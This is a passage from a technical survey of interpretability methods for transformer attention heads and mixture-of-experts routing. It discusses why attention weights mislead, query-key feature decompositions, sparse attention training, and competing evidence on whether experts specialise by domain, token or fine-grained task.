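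Averaging attention weights over heads can hide differences in individual heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word, which models sometimes break. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages don't separate failures from successes, but the weights in a few heads could still differ a lot between the two outcomes.

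### Why a large weight can have a small effect

In the notation of the opening section, a head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. With the final rescaling held fixed, position $j$ therefore contributes directly to the preference for Paris over Rome by

$$A_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad c_j = (u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})\cdot W_O W_V x_j .$$

The attention pattern contains only $A_{ij}$. In this invented example, the position with a quarter of the other's weight has 7.5 times its effect:

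| Position | Weight $A_{ij}$ | Effect per unit of weight $c_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "France" | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

$c_j$ can be low because the copied vector is short. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions that Kobayashi and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 by considering the length of the transformed vectors as well as the weights. This is an improvement, but a long vector may still point in a direction that does not affect the choice between Paris and Rome. Gradients can account for direction too. In 2019, Serrano and Smith removed words from texts to see how soon the decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), rankings that combined each weight with its gradient predicted the important words better than the weights alone.

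Another reason is that a head has to assign its attention weight somewhere, even when no earlier token contains anything it should copy. The weight can then go to a default target, often the first token, whose value vector adds almost nothing. In some MoE models, particular experts help create these targets. A weight of 0.8 on a default target usually means the head is mostly inactive at that position.

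Later layers may also not use the copied information, or another component may cancel it. Conversely, a head can matter through effects that $c_j$ leaves out. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads matter mainly because they change where later heads attend.

### Patching the pattern, the values or the whole output

Patching a head's output tests whether the head matters, but it changes both the attention pattern and the values. To separate their effects, one can copy only the pattern from the other run and keep the values, or copy only the values and keep the pattern. Suppose "France" has a weight of 0.2 and $c = 1$ in the corrupted run, and a weight of 0.6 and $c = 3$ in the clean run, and no other position contributes.

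| Copied from the clean run | Weight | $c$ | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pattern | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Values | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Whole output | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |

The attention pattern and the values each add 0.4 alone, but together they add 1.6. The remaining 0.8 arises because the head multiplies the two, so it can't be attributed to either alone. An explanation that splits the total evenly between them would hide this interaction.

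Which patch has an effect depends on the prompts. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" probably lead to similar attention patterns, so most of the difference is in the values. Another pair of prompts might both mention France and Italy and differ only in a final question about one of them. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the keys and values at both country names are the same in the two runs. If a head at the last token copies different information from these names, its query must have changed how it attends to them.

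In models whose heads share keys and values, overwriting a stored value vector changes every head that uses it, which is eight heads in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Testing a single head requires using the new value only in that head's weighted sum. Setting one attention weight to zero leaves the others summing to less than one, and rescaling them to sum to one increases the weight on all the remaining positions.

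### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A patched pattern can show that attention to "France" matters without showing why the head attends there. For that, one has to explain the score that goes into the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt d} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two hidden states when the other stays fixed. If each hidden state is a sum of features, $x_i = \sum_a f_a v_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b v_b$, the score splits into one term for every pair:

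$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, \frac{v_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the strengths of the features, and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their directions. Suppose one pair has strengths of 2 and 3 and an interaction of 0.5, and another has strengths of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1. They contribute 3 and −1, for a score of 2. This position gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight as a position whose score is 0. A pair that adds the same amount at every position doesn't change the pattern, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

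*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) turned this formula into a method for Anthropic's models. The method fills a gap in the attribution graphs Anthropic published earlier that year, which treated attention patterns as fixed. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", one of these graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

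The method needs a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at every layer. With the features from these autoencoders, Kamath and colleagues list the pairs that contribute most to a score, along with terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They also calculate how much each head carries from a source feature to a target feature in the next layer:

$$f_s\, f_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O W_V\, v_s\big)\, A_{ts}.$$

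This links why a head attends to a token with what information it copies from that token. Connecting only adjacent layers keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. But it also means the effects of feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores, leaving the information the heads copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. They had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than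 half as many heads was enough, so later heads apparently compensate by attending to "Sally".

### How a model checks the colour of a banana

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

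Tracing backwards from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing backwards from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from similar features at "banana", so this input did not explain why one became active and not the other. The difference was in which heads carried the information, with concordance heads carrying it for yellow and discordance heads for red.

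The feature pairs that contribute to the attention scores show how the heads distinguish the two questions. A "yellow" feature in the query and a "banana" feature in the key raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. Pairing "red" with "banana" has the opposite effect. The heads therefore compare the colour with the fruit when computing attention scores, and their values then pass on the result.

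To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the question about yellow and, in the queries of both groups of heads, added a "red" feature and subtracted a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also change the answer. The concordance heads had to be changed more to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No", perhaps because failing any one of several checks is enough to make an answer wrong.

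The same heads appear to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23", Kamath and colleagues found a feature for numbers five apart that interacts with the "5". Again, they found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. They did not report an intervention for this example, so the evidence is weaker than for the banana example.

A head may attend to "banana" because that token's score is high or because something lowers the scores at other positions. The method does not yet select which of these other positions matter, so researchers have to inspect them by hand.

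The word at a position may also be a poor guide to what a head responds to there. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added features about Zambia to the hidden state at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight dropped to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27. The head seems to respond to places that do not belong together, which nobody could have inferred from the word "a".

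A head can also have more than one behaviour. Another head in the same model connects the two tokens of a year, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. The feature pairs looked straightforward on individual examples of years. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed.

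### Finding the directions in the attention weights

Two methods from 2026 explain attention scores without sparse autoencoders. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that they define in advance. For each query $q$, they choose a key $k^+$ that matches it on that property and a key $k^-$ that does not, with everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

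$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

Interactions that do not depend on the match have the same average in both terms of $\Delta C$, so they cancel. A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, ordered by strength. The number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

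Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, using prompts that list objects and then ask for those of one category. For each of five categories, including fruits and animals, a single dimension was enough. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping their coordinates in five random dimensions. But some attention stayed on the original object, so the head must also use something else.

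They also tested prompts that assign nine objects to boxes and then ask which box holds one of them. The model can match either the object's position in the list or the object itself. Position took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either one moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the attention scores remained unexplained.

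The method's main limitation is that researchers must choose a property beforehand, so they cannot use it to discover an unexpected one. In tests on small artificial models, the dimension estimates were also wrong when the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had. The head then stored them in overlapping directions.

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, needs neither chosen properties nor a second prompt. It decomposes the head's own matrix:

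$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k w_k^\top .$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction in the query's hidden state, and $w_k$ is the corresponding direction in the key's hidden state. A hidden state is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so ACC++ treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a possible signal.

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends.
2. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients. This step includes the softmax, so it accounts for competing positions.
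3. Remove the signals in order of their estimated contribution until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Repeat the procedure for the attention heads among the components that sent the removed signals.

The search starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit and needs only one forward pass. On the task of completing sentences with the indirect object, the graphs for Gemma-2 2B averaged 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. The graphs overlapped substantially with circuits found by path patching.

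Because each prompt gets its own graph, Franco and colleagues could compare prompts. In GPT-2 small, the order of the names determined which signals the heads used, while in Pythia-160M smaller changes in wording mattered more. Across prompt languages, the models used many of the same heads but often different signals. Describing a circuit only by its heads would leave out these differences.

A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, based on texts in which the signal was strong. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted those texts significantly better than it fitted random texts. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

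ACC++ defines a signal's causal importance by its effect on the attention weight, not on the model's answer. A signal can be necessary for a head to attend to "France" even if that attention doesn't affect whether the model answers "Paris". Franco and colleagues found that removing signals often affects performance on the indirect-object task, but that is a separate test worth repeating for any other behaviour. Each connection in the graph represents an effect on attention, so the graph also leaves out influences on what a head copies.

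The method also assumes that the matrix's directions correspond to features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates when this is true. In a small artificial model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, training a head to respond to one pair of features aligned its strongest directions with that pair. The paper proves that the alignment is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap only a little. For GPT-2 and Pythia, it could confirm only a consequence of alignment, that a few directions account for most of an attention score. The assumption is therefore plausible, but each direction still needs its own test before it is labelled as a feature.

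### Training a model to use less attention

Another option is to change the model so that it has less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every connection between a query and a key. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. They then trained the model further to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping its prediction loss below a limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections open with a loss limit of 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% open with a limit of 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25. The weights no longer have to sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy can close its gates instead of attending to a default token.

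Draye and colleagues compared circuits in the sparse GPT-2 with those in the original. They ranked heads by patching and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference for the right answer. To copy a letter sequence, the sparse model needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all their tasks and both models, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

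They also built ten attribution graphs covering four kinds of task. For each link between two features, they calculated how much of the effect passed through each head and each query-key pair. On average, reaching 90% of the total attribution took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original, dense GPT-2. In one example, five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the link from "large" to its opposite, "small", whereas the original needed more than forty.

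These numbers show that the sparse model is much easier to explain, but not that the explanation also applies to the original. Both models predict text about equally well, but the additional training may have moved part of the calculation to other heads or into the feed-forward layers. Using the sparse model as a guide to the original would require testing its circuit in the original. The comparison of attribution graphs covers only ten graphs and one small model, which Draye and colleagues trained on sequences of 64 tokens. It also holds all nonlinear steps fixed, so it measures linear contributions, not the results of interventions.

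### Models that attend to their own earlier layers

Attention residuals, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026, allow an unusually direct comparison of attention weights with causal effects. Each attention or feed-forward part receives a weighted average of earlier states at the same token, instead of the plain sum in the residual stream. The model calculates these weights with a softmax, so researchers can record how much each layer takes from each earlier stage.

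Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether those weights reveal which earlier stages matter. He used a 28-layer, 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained from scratch with this design. The model groups layers into blocks to save memory. On each of 200 prompts, it had to find the value that belongs to a key in a short list, with four possible answers. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer.

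| Source | Average weight, attention parts | Drop | Average weight, feed-forward parts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent complete block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest weight did not have the largest effect in either case. In the feed-forward parts, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current block but five times its effect. The most recent complete block received almost a tenth of the weight but had no detectable effect.

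As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary Qwen3 model into the same software, which assigned its weights over blocks by a fixed formula. The weight on the current block averaged 0.84, whatever the input. A plot of these weights would look like evidence of how the model works, although the model had never learned them.

Part of the mismatch in the trained model may come from averaging. Nearly all of the embedding's effect arises in the first third of the layers, while the average weight covers all of them. The weights also come from the last token of correctly answered prompts, but the drops include every prompt. Comparing the two at each layer and position might show closer agreement. The experiment covers only one trained model of this design, which answered 54% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The ablation shifts weight to the remaining sources, so the most recent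 block may still carry useful information that the model can also get elsewhere.

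## What expert routing shows about specialisation

For every token and layer, an MoE model's routing record contains each expert's score, the selected experts and their routing weights. In OLMoE, which selects eight of 64 experts in each of 16 layers, one token produces 1,024 scores and 128 selections. Most studies of specialisation count the selections. Researchers run texts on known subjects through the model and look for experts that are selected unusually often for one subject.

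Running unusually often on medical text is weak evidence that an expert specialises in medicine, because most of the tokens it processes may still come from other text. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of the tokens in a corpus are medical. An expert runs on 40% of these and on 12.5% of all tokens, the average in OLMoE. Medical tokens then account for only 0.02 × 0.40 / 0.125 = 6.4% of the tokens it processes. Even for those tokens, routing records don't show what the expert adds to the residual stream. It might supply facts about diseases, complete long Latin words or handle the punctuation in references.

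*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) raises the same objection to several published examples, including experts that run mostly on particular languages. An expert that often runs on Spanish text has some role in processing Spanish, but it may have many others.

### Four views of specialisation

Researchers disagree about what the tokens that go to one expert have in common.

| View | What the tokens share | Example |
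|---|---|---|
| Broad domain | A subject or type of text | Any token in a medical article |
| Token or syntax | The word itself or its grammatical role | "and", "or" and "but" in any text |
| Fine-grained task | The operation they need, often within one type of text | Closing a bracket in a formula |
| Several unrelated features | No single property | Words for injuries, names of electronic components and endings of brand names |

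According to Herbst and colleagues, the OLMoE and DeepSeek papers reported specialisation by domain, while the Mixtral and OpenMoE papers mostly found that experts respond to tokens or syntax.

Lasy and colleagues repeated Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that selects four of 32 experts in each layer. They gave the model about 10 million tokens from 16 collections, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. For each expert $e$ and collection $u$, they divided the collection's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, $p(u \mid e)/p(u)$. In the medical example above, this ratio is 0.064/0.02 = 3.2. Most ratios were close to 1, although a few experts had clear peaks on code or scientific papers. If each collection had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. The results are good evidence that the experts are not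 divided by collection, but an expert could still specialise in a domain that spans parts of several collections.

The current token alone does not explain routing either. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router selected largely the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Similarly, when Lasy and colleagues predicted an expert's selection from the current token, the average F1 score fell from 0.47 at layer 4 to 0.30 at layer 12.

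### What an expert adds when it runs

The case that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks comes mainly from Herbst and colleagues, who began with the neurons inside experts. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of code, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained a probe on only the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves. If a probe on one neuron does as well as a probe on 64, that neuron probably represents the concept by itself.

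Across 12 models, single neurons in experts often came close to the best score, while those in dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that run a small fraction of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, than in Mixtral. Total parameter count does not explain the difference, because OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size.

Some of this advantage may come from the design of the comparison. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result for each concept, choosing from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only one feed-forward network per layer in a dense model. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens have the concept, a probe that labels every token positive gets an F1 score of 0.95. Unless they rebalanced the tokens after routing, a high score may reflect the router's selection as much as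 the expert's neurons.

An expert may not have a single purpose even if each of its neurons stands for one concept. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, which could stand for 1,024 unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues assume that the router sends each expert related tokens, so that the expert's neurons together perform a single higher-level task.

To find out what that task is, they needed texts on which the expert was active. Selection gives an expert only the opportunity to act, since its output may be close to zero, so they ranked texts by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream,

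$$g_e(x)\,\lVert E_e(x)\rVert_2 ,$$

at the token where it is longest. An expert with a routing weight of 0.5 and an output of length 0.2 adds a vector of length 0.1. With a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 6, it adds one of length 0.6. This is a better measure of activity than the weight alone, although, as with attention heads, a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

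A language model then read the 20 highest-ranking texts for each expert, along with the tokens that the expert's output promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model tried to use the label to distinguish 10 new texts that activated the expert from 10 that activated other experts. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and in Qwen3 many were above 0.9.

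Many labels describe narrow operations. One expert in OLMoE's layer 1 responds to parts of chemical names, such as "amine", and promotes further word fragments. Another, in the last layer, closes brackets in mathematical formulas. An expert in layer 44 of Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. But some labels are closer to describing a domain, such as patents and court cases for one OLMoE expert.

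The researchers then tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 OLMoE experts, they generated sentences in which the expert should run at one word and favour another. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert should run at the second "the" and favour "room". In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight in its layer by direct contribution to the target word's logit. On sentences meant for other experts, it did not run in 80% of cases. However, only eight of the 64 experts in each layer run and the rest contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the logit even slightly is in the top eight. The test shows that the labels predict when an expert runs, but a place in the top eight is weak evidence of how much the expert affects the output.

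Herbst and colleagues' final argument against broad domains uses no labels. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared how an expert's output is distributed across the clusters with the average for its layer. Their score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In OLMoE's late layers, the scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. They take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks.

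But splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower this score, so it should rise for almost any expert. Suppose a layer favours four clusters equally: injuries, diseases, circuits and software. An expert that favours only injuries and circuits, both equally, scores 0.31. If we merge the clusters into medicine and technology, its score drops to 0, because the expert and the layer both favour the two merged clusters equally. An expert with two unrelated roles can therefore also have a low score with few clusters and a high score with many.

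### Which features lead the router to an expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that such mixed experts are the norm. A text corpus contains many more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several, which they think are mostly unrelated. They suggest features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference.

To test this, they looked for the SAE features that raise an expert's chance of selection. An expert runs if its score is above a threshold $\tau_e$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The routing margin is the distance from that threshold:

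$$m_e = s_e - \tau_e .$$

Suppose a layer selects two experts and the other experts' scores are 2, 1 and 0.5. An expert with a score of 1.4 runs because it beats the second-highest of those scores by a margin of 0.4. Lasy and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each active feature adds to this margin. They then ranked features by how much more they add, on average, when the expert runs than when it does not, and counted each feature for at most one expert.

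They also trained a classifier for each expert to predict, from the features active at a token, whether the router would select that expert. The table compares the classifiers' average F1 scores on gpt-oss-20b with those of two alternatives.

| Layer | Current token only | 128 largest coordinates of the hidden state | SAE features (about 128 active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
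| 12 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The features did best except at layer 16, where the SAE reconstructs the hidden state least accurately. A limited number of features, most of which have readable descriptions, accounts for much of the selection. This is more useful than showing that routing can be predicted from a hidden state, which is expected because the router itself chooses experts from a hidden state, and a classifier with the same input and weights would make no mistakes. Lasy and colleagues read the residual stream before the layer's attention and so missed what attention adds. Features taken after attention might improve the prediction.

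Routing also depends on many features at once. At layer 20, the F1 score was 0.28 with only the strongest feature at each token, 0.62 with eight and 0.79 with all of them.

To see whether an expert's features are related, Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe the 20 highest-ranking ones and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, they argue, all 20 should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they would occupy

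$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more alike than a random selection, but much more varied than a single domain would suggest.

A value of 1 is a strict standard for the view that experts specialise in domains. With 50 clusters, anatomy, drugs and surgery might each have their own, and a purely medical expert would then score 3 or more. It would be unlikely to score 11, so the result is still strong evidence against experts specialising in broad domains. It is weaker evidence against them specialising in fine-grained tasks, because the clusters group descriptions by meaning. Closing a bracket in a formula and closing a quotation in a novel could be put in different clusters even if the expert does the same thing for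 both.

In RouterInterp's last step, a language model describes the whole expert after reading texts in which one of the expert's 45 best features is active. The expert runs in some of these texts and not in others. For one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description lists words such as "bruised" and "blister", code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names, and components such as diodes and resistors.

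A second model then predicted from each description whether the expert would run on new texts. The average F1 score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the 100 tokens most often associated with each expert. The descriptions are a clear improvement over the token lists, but they remain imprecise. On gpt-oss-20b, the expert did not run on about half of the texts that matched its description.

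Lasy and colleagues also tested labels written by Herbst and colleagues' method. These scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with the 0.8 or more that Herbst and colleagues reported for most experts. Much of the gap comes from the proportion of positive examples, which was 50% in the original test and 15% in this one. Suppose a label correctly matches 80% of the positive texts and wrongly matches 20% of the negative ones:

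| Test set | Correct matches | False matches | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positive, 10 negative | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 15 positive, 85 negative | 12 | 17 | 3 | 0.55 |

The label is equally good in both rows. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on the balanced set and 0.26 on the other. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter definition of a match. Their positive texts included ordinary cases where the router selected the expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues took theirs from the expert's strongest outputs. A label can describe an expert's strongest outputs well and still miss most of the tokens on which the expert runs.

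### Why similar hidden states go to similar experts

Neither set of results explains why the router groups tokens as it does. Part of the reason is the linearity of the scores, on which Wang and colleagues base their bound. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the router's inputs for two tokens, and let $\Pi$ project onto the directions in which hidden states vary most. Then

$$\lVert W_R x_i - W_R x_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W_R\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(x_i-x_j)\rVert \;+\; \lVert W_R(I-\Pi)(x_i-x_j)\rVert .$$

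The left side is the difference between the two tokens' scores. It is at most the difference between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the router's greatest sensitivity to those directions, plus a remainder. The remainder is small if the hidden states hardly differ in other directions. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores.

Similar expert usage does not imply similar hidden states. If a router reads only the first two coordinates of a hidden state, each expert gets the same score for (2, 1, 0) as for (2, 1, 9), even though the two states are far apart. Wang and colleagues' measurements show the same asymmetry. They say in their abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert usage, but the proof and the measurements support only sufficiency.

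The bound also applies to experts' scores, not to which experts are selected. If two experts have almost the same score, a small change in the hidden state can decide which of them runs. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions. The highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the expert at a lower rank, such as sixth, changed for more than 40% of tokens. The lowest-ranked of the selected experts are therefore weak evidence about what a token has in common with others.

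This account can explain why some experts appear to specialise in a domain. Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones. Pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and their expert usage was correspondingly less similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from the arrangement of hidden states and not from the router. The bound does not justify a conclusion this strong, because training adjusts the hidden states, the router and the experts together. The hidden states may be arranged as they are partly because this helps the router send tokens to useful experts.

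Wang and colleagues also looked for specialisation by problem. They took solutions to 30 competition maths questions, written by 60 different models, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was about 60% both for solutions to the same question by different models and for solutions to different questions by the same model. It was higher for two solutions to the same question by the same model. The writer's style therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the question does.

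All the texts were mathematical, so this result does not rule out an expert for mathematics. The 60% overlap is also hard to interpret without a chance level, because two random sets that each contain three quarters of a layer's experts would overlap by 60% on average, and smaller sets would overlap by less.

Results from prompts alone can be misleading too. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost identical experts while the model read them. Expert usage diverged only once the model began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues suspect this happens because gpt-oss starts most of its answers in a similar way. They did not see this convergence in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first.

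### How training affects specialisation

Load balancing influences which differences between tokens the router can use. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as a shared part plus an individual one, $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$. The shared part adds $W_R\mu$ to every token's expert scores. If this term favoured certain experts, they would receive too many tokens and the balancing loss would rise. Training therefore pushes $W_R\mu$ towards the same value for every expert, and adding the same value to every score doesn't change which experts are selected. The proof assumes small scores and no other training objective, so real routers should show this effect only partly.

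In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens become more similar with depth, and what they share has little effect on routing. Trinity Mini, which was trained without a balancing loss, does not show this pattern. But its developers also used a different optimiser, and its hidden states do not become more similar with depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of load balancing.

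The tokens that the balancing covers determine what counts as shared. If they all come from one medical article, the shared part includes whatever marks the text as medical, and the router learns to ignore it. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested this with Wikipedia articles in eight languages. The languages mostly use different scripts, so the right domain for most tokens was clear. They trained small models with 32 experts and measured the share of each expert's tokens that came from that expert's most common language.

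When the balancing loss covered one sequence at a time, the models could use all experts evenly or specialise by language, but not both. Covering up to 64 sequences at once largely removed this conflict. The choice of balancing method made much less difference. In models 35 times larger, covering more sequences also improved predictions, although Falke and colleagues did not measure specialisation in those models.

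Models trained with a router that assigned every token to experts by language made worse predictions than models with learned routing. The best results came from assigning only the half of the tokens most typical of one language this way and letting the model route the rest, such as digits and punctuation. So even with domains as sharply separated as these languages, the best routing was only partly by domain.

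In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) proved that an MoE model can have one expert per factual task. In their single-layer construction, for a task such as completing "The capital of France is", one attention head encodes the sentence pattern and another the country. The router uses only the pattern, and the selected expert contains the table of countries and capitals. Nandakumar and colleagues also trained one-layer models on facts of this kind, but each task spread over several experts, with or without load balancing. A clear match between tasks and experts appeared only with an added loss that rewarded sending each task to its assigned expert. Accuracy was about the same in all cases, so ordinary training put little pressure on the models to use one expert per task.

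These results make it less surprising that developers have reported different kinds of specialisation. Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between models.

### Whether the findings conflict

Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with both of the others. If a hidden state is approximately a sum of features with strengths $f_a$ and directions $v_a$, an expert's score is approximately

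$$s_e \approx \sum_a f_a\,(r_e \cdot v_a),$$

where $r_e$ is the expert's row in the router matrix. That row can point partly towards a feature for injuries and partly towards one for electronic components, so that a strong value of either is enough for selection. Two very different hidden states then go to the same expert, which the bound permits. The row could equally well respond to one narrow feature. The linearity of the router helps to explain why SAE features predict routing, but it does not determine whether an expert's features belong together.

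Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues partly measure different things. The labels describe the texts on which an expert's output is largest, while RouterInterp describes the tokens on which the expert runs. Both could be right if an expert runs on many unrelated tokens but contributes strongly to only one kind. One could easily check this by measuring the length of the vector that the expert adds for each group of related features RouterInterp finds for it. If nearly all the long vectors belong to one group, the expert has one main task, and its other selections may mostly result from load balancing.

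If several groups have long vectors, the two accounts conflict. Herbst and colleagues' argument for treating an expert as a unit depends on the router sending it related tokens, and RouterInterp's clusters suggest that the tokens are often unrelated. Herbst and colleagues could still be right if the tokens differ in subject but need the same operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing they need.

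Removing neurons from an expert could settle whether it performs one operation across unrelated subjects or has a separate role in each. Researchers would choose two groups of tokens that both produce large outputs from the expert, such as words for injuries and words for electronic components. They would find the neurons whose removal most damages the model's predictions after the injury words, then remove the same neurons on the electronics words. If the expert performs one operation for both, predictions should get worse there too. If it has separate roles, the damage should be barely greater than from removing randomly chosen neurons that are equally active. Comparing the words that the expert favours would be less conclusive, because one operation can lead to different words in different subjects.

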